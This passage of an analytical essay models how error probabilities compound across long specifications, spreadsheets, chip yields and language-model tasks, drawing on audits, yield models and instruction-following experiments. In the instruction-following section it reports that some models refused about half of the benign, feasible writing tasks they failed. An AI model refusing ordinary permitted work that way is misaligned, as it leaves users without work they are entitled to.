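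That guarantee is conservative. In this example, a pair is error-free with probability 1 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.0008 = 96.08%, so the chance that all 150 pairs are error-free is 0.25%, compared with 0.23% under independence. Even if an error in one clause raised the chance of an error in the other clause of its pair to 50%, the chance of at least one error overall would still be 99.0%.

When errors come in larger clumps, Arratia and colleagues apply the approximation to the clumps instead of the individual errors. If the average clump contains c errors, the chance of at least one error is about 1 − e^(−np/c). With six expected errors in clumps of ten, this gives 45.1%, close to the exact 45.5%. In the 50 workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited, each mistake produced about ten wrong cells on average, so c was also about ten. In the running example, the chance of an error falls below one half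 only if the average clump has about nine or more wrong clauses.

Weak dependence matters much more if it connects every clause to every other. Kai Lai Chung and Paul Erdős proved that the chance of at least one error is no less than the square of the average number of errors divided by the average of the squared number. If every pair of clauses in the running example is uncorrelated, the chance of an error is therefore at least 86%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.067, the average that Vasileva measured between instructions, the guaranteed minimum falls to 23%.

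Even a correlation of 0.067 matters, because each clause has 299 others to be correlated with. If one clause is wrong, about 26 of the others would be wrong on average, compared with 6 under independence. At the 23% limit, fewer than a quarter of specifications would contain any errors, and those would have about 27 wrong clauses each. Differences in authors' skill can produce this kind of correlation, because a careless author has a higher error rate on every clause.

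## What if some elements or authors are more error-prone than others?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives every element the same error rate. It slightly understates the chance of an error in a specification if the clauses vary in difficulty, and overstates it, sometimes by a lot, if authors vary in skill.

Bradley and McDaid cite Panko's estimate that people make undetected errors in 0.5% of simple actions, such as typing, and 5% of complex ones, such as writing a program. A mix of two-thirds at 0.5% and one-third at 5% averages 2%, the rate in the running example. Suppose every specification has 200 easy clauses at 0.5% and 100 hard ones at 5%. The chance of at least one error is then 99.8%, as before. Now suppose all clauses are equally hard, but two-thirds of authors have a 0.5% error rate and the other third a 5% rate. The chance that a randomly chosen author's specification contains an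 error falls to 85%, although the expected number of wrong clauses is 6 in both cases.

### Easy and hard clauses in one specification

If one clause has an error rate of 2% + d, another has a rate of 2% − d, and errors are independent, both clauses are right with probability (0.98 − d)(0.98 + d) = 0.98² − d². Any difference between the rates therefore makes at least one error slightly more likely than if both rates were 2%.

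For n clauses, the result follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the nth root of the product of n non-negative numbers is never more than their average. Apply this to the probabilities 1 − pᵢ, whose average is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average error rate. Raising both sides to the power n gives:

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n

The left side is the true chance of no errors, and the right side is the formula's estimate. With 200 easy and 100 hard clauses, the true chance is 0.217%, against 0.233% from the formula. The difference is also small in shorter specifications. If 10 of 50 clauses have an 8% error rate and the other 40 have 0.5%, the average is again 2%, and the true chance of at least one error is 64.5%, against 63.6% from the formula. The effect is large only if a few clauses are very likely to be wrong. If one clause in 50 is always wrong and the others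 never are, the average is still 2%, but every specification contains an error.

Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general result in 1956. If errors are independent and their average rate is fixed, the number of errors is most spread out when all the rates are equal (*Remembering Wassily Hoeffding*, 2009). The variance formula in *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) shows that unequal rates reduce the variance by the sum of (pᵢ − p̄)². In the example with easy and hard clauses, the standard deviation of the number of errors falls only from 2.42 to 2.40.

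If we know the average error rate, differences between clauses hardly matter. But an average measured on simple elements will be too low for complex ones. Bregar (2008), in *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models*, therefore argues that the error rate should depend on each cell's complexity. He compares two spreadsheets that do the same calculation, one with nine simple cells and the other with five cells, including a formula that nests operations three levels deep. If every cell has a 2% error rate, the chance of an error is 16.6% for the longer version and 9.6% for the shorter one. But if the nested formula is wrong more than about one time in ten, and the other cells stay at 2%, the shorter version is more likely to contain an error.

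Bregar proposes several measures of a formula's complexity, including its depth of nesting, its number of conditions and its distance from the cells it refers to. To score distance, he multiplies the number of columns by the number of rows between the formula and each cell it refers to, then adds up these products to get Δ. The score is 1 − e^(−0.01Δ), so a single reference to a cell five columns and ten rows away scores 0.39. A reference along the same row scores zero however distant it is, which Bregar recognises as a flaw. He describes the measures as unvalidated work in progress and does not convert them into error rates. Nested temporal operators might similarly make a clause more error-prone, but adjusting p for them would require measuring the effect.

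### Careful and careless authors

Now let each author have one error rate, P, for every clause, and let P vary between authors with an average of p̄. An author with rate P writes n correct clauses with probability (1 − P)^n. As a function of P, this is a convex curve, meaning that it never falls below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p̄ gives:

(1 − P)^n ≥ (1 − p̄)^n − n(1 − p̄)^(n−1) × (P − p̄)

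Averaging both sides over all authors removes the last term, because P − p̄ averages to zero. The average chance of an error-free specification is therefore at least (1 − p̄)^n. This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The share of specifications with errors is then at most 1 − (1 − p̄)^n.

In the example with two types of author, careful authors write an error-free specification 22% of the time and careless authors almost never do. Two-thirds of authors are careful, so about 15% of all specifications are error-free, compared with 0.2% if every author had a 2% error rate. Careless authors average 15 wrong clauses per specification, and nearly all of the extra errors are in specifications that would contain an error anyway.

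### Why differences between authors look like correlated errors

A reviewer who does not know which type of author wrote a specification should start by giving each clause a 2% chance of being wrong. If the first clause turns out to be wrong, the probability that the author is careless rises from one-third to five-sixths, because careless authors produce five-sixths of all errors. The chance that the next clause is wrong is then 5/6 × 5% + 1/6 × 0.5% = 4.25%.

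If a reviewer knows whether the author is careless or careful, finding one error doesn't change the chance that the next clause is wrong, which is still 5% for a careless author and 0.5% for a careful one. Errors are therefore independent for a known author. When the author is unknown, they are correlated, even though no mistake causes another. The correlation between errors in any two clauses equals the variance of the authors' error rates divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean rate. In this example it is 0.023.

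Real authors do not come in only two types. Bradley and McDaid describe uncertainty about a spreadsheet's error rate with a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b. If authors' rates follow it, their mean is a/(a + b) and the correlation between two clauses by the same author is 1/(a + b + 1). The number of wrong clauses then has a *beta-binomial* distribution, and the chance of no errors is:

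b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next clause is right, given that all the earlier ones were. With a = 2 and b = 98, the mean error rate is 2% and the correlation is 1/101, or about 0.01. For 300 clauses the product is 98/100 × 99/101 × 100/102 and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (98 × 99)/(398 × 399), or 6.1%, so the chance of at least one error is about 94%.

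The table gives results for other correlations, always with 300 clauses and a mean rate of 2%.

| Correlation between clauses | Standard deviation of authors' error rates | Chance of at least one error | Average number of wrong clauses, if there are any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 points | 99.5% | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 points | 94% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 points | 66% | 9.1 |
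| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 48% | 12.6 |

A correlation of 0.01 requires only ordinary differences in skill, with about 80% of authors having error rates between 0.5% and 3.9%. A correlation of 0.1 requires much larger differences. Half of all authors would get fewer than one clause in 600 wrong, while a minority would make enough errors to raise the average to 2%.

The beta-binomial distribution also describes a process in which all authors are alike but each error makes later ones more likely. An urn starts with 2 red balls and 98 white ones, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If each red ball drawn represents a wrong clause, 300 draws give exactly the same probabilities as the model with a = 2 and b = 98. UNC's *Lecture 12* (2012) says similarly that the negative binomial, a related distribution for counts, can arise either because rates differ or because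 events are not independent.

Counting the errors in one specification per author cannot show whether authors differ in skill or whether one error leads to others in the same document. Two specifications from each author would help. Authors who make many errors in one will tend to make many in the other if skill differs, but not if errors only lead to more errors within a document.

If authors differ, checking part of a specification gives information about the rest. Bradley and McDaid use this to estimate error rates in partly reviewed spreadsheets. After a reviewer finds x errors in m formulas, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + m − x. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 clauses of the running example and finds no errors, starting from a = 2 and b = 98. The estimated error rate for the other 250 clauses falls from 2% to 1.3%, and the chance that they contain at least one error falls from 92% to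 86%. If every author were known to have a 2% error rate, that chance would stay at 99.4% whatever the reviewer found. The method assumes that the reviewer notices every error, which Bradley and McDaid acknowledge is unrealistic.

### How uneven are real spreadsheets?

In the audit of 50 workbooks, 68% had wrong results in less than 2% of their formulas, but about a tenth had them in more than 5%. Powell and colleagues suggest that error rates depend on the developer's skill and the situation being modelled.

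To fit a model to the number of mistakes per workbook, let each workbook have its own expected number, drawn from a gamma distribution, which is like the beta but has no upper limit. Given that expected number, let the actual number follow a *Poisson distribution*, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. The result is the negative binomial distribution. If λ is the average number of mistakes over all workbooks, then:

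probability of no mistakes = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)

The shape parameter α measures how similar the workbooks' error rates are. When α is very large, the rates are nearly equal and the formula approaches e^(−λ). A small α means that a few workbooks contain most of the mistakes.

The 281 wrong-result instances give λ = 5.62. With α = 1, the chance of a clean workbook is 1/6.62, or 15%, which predicts 7.6 clean workbooks out of 50. The auditors found seven, whereas the model with equal rates predicted 0.2. This agreement proves little by itself, because a suitable α could match almost any number of clean workbooks. As a further check, on the broader count that includes bad practices, an α of 1.33 matches the three clean workbooks and predicts a median of 8 instances among the others, close to the actual 7. But it gives only about a 3% chance that any workbook would have as many as 65 instances, the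 audit's maximum, so the real distribution seems to have a longer tail.

The second audit allows a better test because Powell and colleagues list the number of errors in each of its 25 workbooks. An α of 0.4 matches the number of workbooks with no errors, which is nine, and the other rows of the table show how well it predicts the rest.

| Errors in the workbook | Actual number of workbooks | Predicted with equal rates | Predicted with α = 0.4 |
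| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| 11 or more | 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

This is a good fit, though 25 workbooks from five organisations are a small sample.

Both values of α reflect differences in workbook size as well as skill. The audited workbooks varied enormously in size, and a large workbook can have many expected errors even if its author is careful. If size and error rate were unrelated, size would account for some of the variation, and authors' error rates would vary less than α = 1 suggests. But the largest workbooks probably have fewer mistakes per formula because of copying. Their lower error rates would partly offset their size, so error rates could vary more than error counts do. Estimating the variation in error rates properly would require the number of distinct formulas and the number of mistakes in each workbook.

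If expected errors in 300-clause specifications were as uneven as in the 50 workbooks, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 1/7, or 86%. With the α of 0.4 from the second audit, it would be 67%. The two α values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.02 and 0.05. A correlation of 0.1 would require an α of about 0.2, so the 48% in the earlier table requires more unevenness than either audit found, even though the unevenness in both audits includes differences in size.

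Powell and colleagues did not measure this, but they had the impression that organisations don't give their most important work to their most careful people. One of the best spreadsheets in the second audit scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake would do little harm, while error-prone ones at a financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions.

### Chip makers had the same problem

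A chip without spare parts works only if it has no serious defects. Chip makers call the proportion that work the *yield*. If defects are independent and every chip is equally exposed to them, the yield is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of defects per chip. By the 1960s, this formula was predicting far too low a yield for large chips. Defects cluster on the silicon wafers that chips are cut from, so some chips have many defects and others have none.

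*Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits* (Murphy, 1964) let the density of defects vary from chip to chip. The expected yield is then the average of e^(−λ) over the possible densities, which by Jensen's inequality is at least as high as the yield at the average density. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) and *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev) describe other distributions that later engineers tried. The table compares them for a chip with six expected defects, to match the six expected errors in the running example.

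| How defect density varies | Yield | Yield with six expected defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | e^(−λ) | 0.25% |
| Triangular distribution (Murphy) | ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ)² | 2.8% |
| Exponential distribution (Seeds) | 1/(1 + λ) | 14% |
| Gamma distribution, with α = 0.4 | (1 + λ/α)^(−α) | 33% |

Okabe and colleagues proposed the gamma version in 1972, and Charles Stapper of IBM made it popular. It is the same negative binomial model as the one for the workbooks. Stapper's *On a composite model to the IC yield problem* (1975) showed that this two-parameter model fit a set of published yields as well as a rival model with more parameters. By 1991, his *On Murphy's yield integral* was discussing the "demise" of Murphy's formula. Chip designers still use the negative binomial, for example in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026)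 and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026).

The closest parallel to a long specification may be a circuit board with thousands of solder joints. Tegethoff and Chen (1995), in *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's*, compared predicted and actual yields for four Hewlett-Packard boards. They started from 1 − (1 − p)^n but found that solder defects were clustered. For the largest board, with 11,490 joints, the model that assumed independence predicted about 10% of the actual yield, while the clustered model predicted 98% of it.

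That comparison favors the clustered model, because Tegethoff and Chen had used this board and one other to estimate α at about 0.4. The remaining two boards are a fairer test. For one of similar complexity, the clustered model predicted 105% of the actual yield, while the independence model predicted 44%. For a simpler board, the figures were 65% and 32%. The simpler board had lower defect rates and a smaller α (more clustering), so the α estimated on complex boards did not transfer well to it. An α estimated from spreadsheets may not transfer well to specifications either.

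According to Leachman, the independent model remains accurate for small chips with fewer than one expected defect. The same is true of short specifications. For 10 clauses with an average error rate of 2%, the independent model gives an 18.3% chance of at least one error, and a correlation of 0.01 between errors in different clauses lowers that only to about 17.6%.

### Do larger artifacts have higher error rates?

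In the formula, size affects only n, but p could also rise with size. Someone writing a long specification has more definitions to remember and more earlier clauses to keep consistent with the new ones. The second spreadsheet audit provides weak evidence that the error rate rises with size. Only two of the ten workbooks from the two largest organisations were error-free, and Powell and colleagues suggest that the workbooks' size and complexity may be the reason. But large workbooks would also be less likely to be error-free if the error rate were constant.

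If the error rate rises with length, a rate measured on short specifications will be too low for long ones. Suppose authors get 2% of clauses wrong in short specifications but 4% in specifications of 300 clauses. The running example would then have 12 expected errors instead of 6, although the chance of at least one would barely change, because it is already 99.8%. That chance could change much more with more careful authors. For example, if their error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one error in 300 clauses would rise from 26% to 45%.

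## Has independence been tested directly?

Testing independence directly requires many documents written by one author under the same conditions, and a reliable way to find every error in them. This is impractical with people, but a language model can write thousands of short texts, and a program can check them all if the requirements are simple enough.

### Up to twelve instructions at once

Vasileva gave 15 language models short writing tasks, each with 1 to 12 instructions. The instructions were of 36 kinds, such as writing exactly five sentences, avoiding a certain letter, or making the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A program drew the instructions for each task at random, rejected lists that contradicted themselves, shuffled the order and added a topic such as renewable energy. Other programs then checked separately whether the text followed each instruction, so no person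 or model had to judge it. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The experiment produced about 314,000 checks, excluding some deliberately impossible tasks.

For each pair of instructions, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failing one and failing the other, among tasks with equally long lists. The correlation would be 0 if failures were independent and 1 if the two instructions always failed together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, and just over half were within 0.05 of zero. The lowest value was −0.055, so there was almost no sign that one failure made another less likely.

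The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. One pair depended on the number of sentences, another on the numbers in the text and a third on its layout.

Lists whose instructions depend on the same feature should be easier to satisfy in full, if the individual success rates are equal. For example, if a model follows each of two instructions half the time, it has a 25% chance of following both when failures are independent, but a 37.5% chance when they have a correlation of 0.5. Vasileva's conclusion that failures are so nearly independent that nobody can make a list easier by choosing which instructions to combine is therefore slightly too strong.

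### Why 5.7% and not 0.08%

When given eight instructions, the models followed 40.7% of them on average, and 5.7% of responses followed all eight. If each instruction had an independent 40.7% chance of being followed, 0.407^8, or 0.08%, of responses would follow all eight. The actual figure is more than 70 times higher.

Most of this discrepancy comes from averaging over models with different success rates. When given eight instructions, GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 12.1%. If failures were independent within each model, GPT-5.5 would follow all eight 17% of the time, and the average rate across the 15 models would be 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that average, much as careful authors produce most of the error-free work in a group that includes careless ones.

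This accounts for a factor of about 20 and leaves a factor of nearly 4 unexplained. The measured correlation explains some of that remaining factor. If each model's successes follow a beta-binomial distribution with a correlation of 0.067, the average rises to 2.7%.

| Method | Responses that follow all eight instructions |
| --- | --- |
| One average success rate for all models, independent failures | 0.08% |
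| A separate rate for each model, independent failures | 1.5% |
| A separate rate for each model, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Actual result | 5.7% |

The remaining gap probably reflects common causes that affected only some of the models. Vasileva's correlation for each pair of instructions is a median over models, so a fault in three or four of the 15 hardly changes it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its final answer between the required tags in only 47% of its responses. In the others, the checking programs read the whole response, including its working, which could make it fail many instructions at once. Gemini followed 30.2% of individual instructions in the eight-instruction tasks. If all of those successes came from responses that followed every instruction, they would add 2 percentage points to the average over the 15 models. Refusals are another common cause, because a refusal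 is likely to break most of the instructions together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible tasks they failed.

Individual models also did better than independence predicts. GPT-5.5 followed every instruction in at least half of its responses to six-instruction tasks, compared with the 40% predicted from its average success rate per instruction. Claude 4.7 Opus did so in at least half of its responses to five-instruction tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. Some of this excess may come from the choice of tasks, because the program rejected about 61% of six-instruction lists as contradictory, and the remaining lists may have tended to group easy instructions together.

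Vasileva also directly compares the models' success rates with those predicted by independence. The models beat the prediction by 26 percentage points with one instruction, but by only 1 point with twelve. This advantage cannot measure dependence, because a single instruction has nothing to be correlated with. The prediction seems to use success rates averaged over lists of all lengths, which are too low for short lists.

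### The error rate rises with the number of instructions

The models' success rate per instruction clearly depended on how many instructions they had. They followed 71% of instructions given one at a time, but only 41% when given eight at once. Vasileva fits the rate for k instructions with 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each further instruction lowers it by about 8% in relative terms.

Yet the compounding formula gives nearly the right answer if one ignores the falling success rate. Starting from the 71% for single instructions, it predicts that 6.2% of responses will follow all eight instructions and 1.6% will follow all twelve. The actual figures were 5.7% and 1.4%. Ignoring the falling success rate makes the prediction too high, while ignoring correlation and the differences between models makes it too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. A curve of the form (1 − p)^n can therefore fit the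 data well even when the error rate isn't constant and the errors aren't independent.

An earlier experiment separates the two assumptions more clearly. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on writing tasks with up to ten instructions and programming tasks with up to six style rules. They predicted how often six of the models would follow every instruction in a task by multiplying the success rates for each instruction. For ten writing instructions, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each rate with the instruction given alone, but by only 2 points when they measured it with the other nine present. For six programming rules, the errors were 31 points and 1 point, respectively.

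So for these models, independence was a good approximation, but only when the error rates were measured with the same number of rules. Some rates changed greatly as rules were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 97% to 2%.

*ComplexIF* covers some newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B, and suggests more dependence. It spreads up to three instructions over a conversation and checks whether the last response obeys all of them. Most of the 14 models succeed about a third as often with three instructions as with one, whether their success rate with one is 16% or 41%. If failures were independent and the rate constant, a model at 16% would succeed only 3% as often with three instructions, and a model at 41% only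 17% as often. But the benchmark includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved in at least one of eight attempts. This filter probably removes more of the hard three-instruction tasks than of the hard one-instruction tasks, which would inflate the models' success rates with three instructions. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which presumably have lower error rates, and it is unknown whether their errors are also less correlated.

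### One misread picture, many failures

Failures can also be highly correlated. In an earlier conference abstract, Vasileva describes a second experiment, in which ten image-capable models made selections from computer-generated scenes under up to eight constraints. The correlation between failures was 0.89. A single factor, how accurately the model perceived the scene, explained 87.9% of the variation in joint failures.

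With a correlation of 0.89, compounding almost disappears. If a model meets each of eight constraints half the time, its chance of meeting all eight is 0.4% under independence but 43% under a beta-binomial distribution with that correlation. A person who misunderstands how an infusion pump works can get many clauses of its specification wrong, just as a model that misreads a picture can fail many constraints.

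Vasileva's retry experiment tests a different kind of independence, between attempts at the same task. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each made five attempts, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt followed every instruction. If the attempts were independent, retries would raise the success rate by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points, according to the formula Lorge and Solomon used for groups of people. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of the prediction.

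The five texts were almost always different, so Vasileva concludes that the models were making the same mistakes in new words. But the attempts could succeed less often than predicted without influencing one another. If a model always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but retrying doesn't help. Differences between tasks have the same effect as differences between authors had on specifications.

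### Does the risk per minute stay constant?

A long task is also a chain of elements if any failed step ruins the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives AI agents software and research tasks and records how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the compounding formula with minutes as the elements. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because the second hour is as risky as the first. This model fitted METR's results for agents up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as well as METR's own curve did.

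In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the *Weibull distribution*, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. The probability of completing a task of length t is

e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the risk per minute is constant. If κ is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. The following month, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis and put κ at about 0.6 for most models.

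The table shows what this change implies for tasks shorter or longer than the length at which the success rate is 50%.

| Task length, relative to the 50% length | Constant risk (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The constant-risk model is therefore too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The task length at which an agent is highly reliable is especially hard to extrapolate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% length and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is one hour and β is 1, this formula gives 99% reliability on tasks of up to 36 seconds. For the same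 h, constant risk gives 52 seconds, and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 3 seconds. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve for seven others, so the data don't show which figure is right.

Even if the Weibull curve is accurate, it does not show that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is 50% for one-hour tasks and 41% for two-hour tasks, although the risk within each task is constant. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any METR curve with β of 1 or less could arise from a mixture of tasks with constant risk. It also proves that if β is below 1, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

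Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. That suggests large differences between tasks.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, giving each model a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps in the longer version. Much of this drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The agents' success rate on tasks twice as long as those they complete half the time is still about 35%, rather than the 25% that a constant risk of failure would give, but a falling risk during the task may not be the reason.

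### Errors inside one long answer

Yann LeCun and others have applied the compounding formula to language models themselves. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that only about 5 to 10% of tokens are "key", meaning that they depend on distant context or settle something important. Their model is

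probability that the answer is right ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k of the n tokens are key, and e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and other tokens.

Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not by itself make the whole answer safer. With 1,000 tokens and an average error rate of 1%, an answer is right about 0.004% of the time if all tokens are equally risky, and about 0.003% of the time if all the risk is in 90 key tokens. The optimistic conclusion also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, and that other tokens become safer as context accumulates. If the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the length, an answer four times as long has only twice as many. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis of other research, and nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for both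 key and other tokens on the same task.

Their distinction resembles the one between root formulas and copied cells. A long document may contain few real decisions, in which case n should be the number of decisions. But if each clause in a specification states a new requirement, the number of decisions grows as fast as the number of clauses.

Experiments on repetitive tasks point the other way, towards errors that accumulate faster than the formula predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet replace letters according to a rule, add long numbers and multiply strings of quantum operators. Not every model did every task. On all 19 combinations of model and task variant, accuracy fell faster with length than a constant error rate allows. Hou and colleagues describe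 it with

probability that all N steps are right = e^(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the initial error rate per step and α, between 1.003 and 1.10 in their data, is how much that rate grows with each further step. If β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.03, a model gets 10 steps right 99% of the time, 50 steps 81% of the time and 100 steps only 15% of the time. At a constant 0.1% per step, it would get 100 steps right 90% of the time.

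Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but their accuracy curves record only whether the whole answer was right. The curves therefore can't show whether one error leads to another or every step is harder in a longer problem. Positive dependence alone would make error-free answers more common than independence would, so it can't explain why they are rarer. Either the error rate per step rises with length or errors are negatively dependent, and the first seems much more likely given Zhao's results.

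Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest a mechanism. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and also found that a constant error rate per output token fitted badly. In their model, a language model's attention, the process by which it picks out relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies add up over the length of the problem, and the answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, where errors can go in two directions, accuracy on a problem of length c is

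1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate chosen to give the same 63% at length 100 would give 87% at length 30 and 40% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fits most of their tasks well but fails completely on one, which they had to modify before it applied.

These results do not contradict METR's. Hou and colleagues' tasks repeat the same operation, so accuracy can fall steeply as the number of steps grows. METR's tasks vary in kind as well as length, and the easy ones keep average accuracy up at long lengths.

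### Following instructions and writing clauses

A model given eight instructions has to satisfy all of them in the same few sentences, so avoiding a letter can make it harder to meet a word count. Someone writing a specification can work on one clause at a time and return to clause 12 after finishing clause 200. Error rates may therefore rise much less steeply for people writing clauses than they did for models going from one instruction to eight. The error rates themselves don't transfer to specifications either. GPT-5.5 broke 1.6% of instructions when given one at a time, close to the 2% in the running example, but 20% when given eight.

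The correlation of 0.067 could be too low for specifications. Vasileva's program chose instructions at random from 36 varied kinds, while the clauses about an infusion pump repeatedly involve the same door, motor and alarm, and one author interprets them all. The correlation could also be too high, because some of the models' failures occurred together for reasons that have no close parallel in a person's work, such as writing a table in the wrong format.

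The exact correlation between errors matters more for 300 clauses than for eight instructions. In the earlier text experiment with 14 models and 30 kinds of instruction, Vasileva measured an average correlation of only 0.017. In the beta-binomial model, a 300-clause specification with a 2% error rate per clause has an 88% chance of at least one error if the correlation is 0.017, and about 59% if it is 0.067, even though both correlations are close to zero.

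None of these experiments had people or machines write clauses. A direct test would have many authors formalise short and long versions of the same list of requirements, and would check every clause against a correct one. It could then measure how often the same author gets two clauses wrong, whether those clauses share a term or an operator, and whether the error rate is higher in the long version.

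## Does one wrong clause make the whole specification wrong?

The compounding formula gives the probability that a spreadsheet's answer is wrong, or that a specification permits something dangerous, only if any single error is enough to cause that outcome.

Whether one wrong cell makes a spreadsheet's result wrong depends partly on whether that cell is in the chain of formulas leading to the result. Even an error inside the chain may have no effect. If an IF formula chooses between two calculations, for example, a mistake in one of them has no effect on the result until the inputs make the formula choose it.

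In their second audit, Powell and colleagues corrected each of the 117 confirmed errors separately and recorded the change in what they judged to be the most important cell that depended on it. Forty-seven corrections changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. They could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the others, and it was below 10% for 47 of them and above 100% for four. The largest error was over $100 million. So about 60% of the errors mattered if any change counts, but about 17% did if the change must be at least 10%.

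The researchers had expected most spreadsheets to calculate a few key outputs, but many contained hundreds or thousands of results that no other cell used. Panko's claim that a mistake almost anywhere makes the bottom line wrong is hard to apply to a spreadsheet with so many final results.

### Clauses as sets of behaviours

Each clause in a specification allows some of the system's possible behaviours and forbids the rest. "And" joins the clauses, so the specification allows only the behaviours that every clause allows. If clause i allows the set Aᵢ, the whole specification allows the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. An error in one clause replaces its set with a wrong one, but this changes what the specification allows only if it changes the intersection.

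Here is a different specification for the infusion pump, with four clauses that overlap.

| Clause | In plain words | In temporal logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The pump never runs while its door is open. | G not (running and open) |
| 2 | Whenever the door is open, the pump is locked. | G (open → locked) |
| 3 | The pump never runs while it is locked. | G not (running and locked) |
| 4 | The pump runs sooner or later. | F running |

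At any moment the pump is running or stopped, open or closed, and locked or unlocked, which makes eight combinations. The first three clauses allow four of them. The pump may run only if it is closed and unlocked, and when stopped it may be in any state except open and unlocked. Clause 1 is redundant because clause 2 requires an open pump to be locked and clause 3 forbids a locked pump from running. Clause 4 rules out a pump that never runs.

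The next table shows six ways to get one of these clauses wrong while the other three are right.

| Mistake | Kind of error | Change in what the specification allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 1 lacks its G | Too weak | None |
| Clause 3 lacks its G | Too weak | After the first moment, a locked pump may run if its door is closed |
| Clause 1 forbids running while open or locked | Too strict | None |
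| Clause 2 locks the pump exactly when the door is open | Too strict | A nurse can no longer lock a closed pump |
| Clause 2 reads G (open → open) | True of every behaviour | A stopped pump may be open and unlocked |
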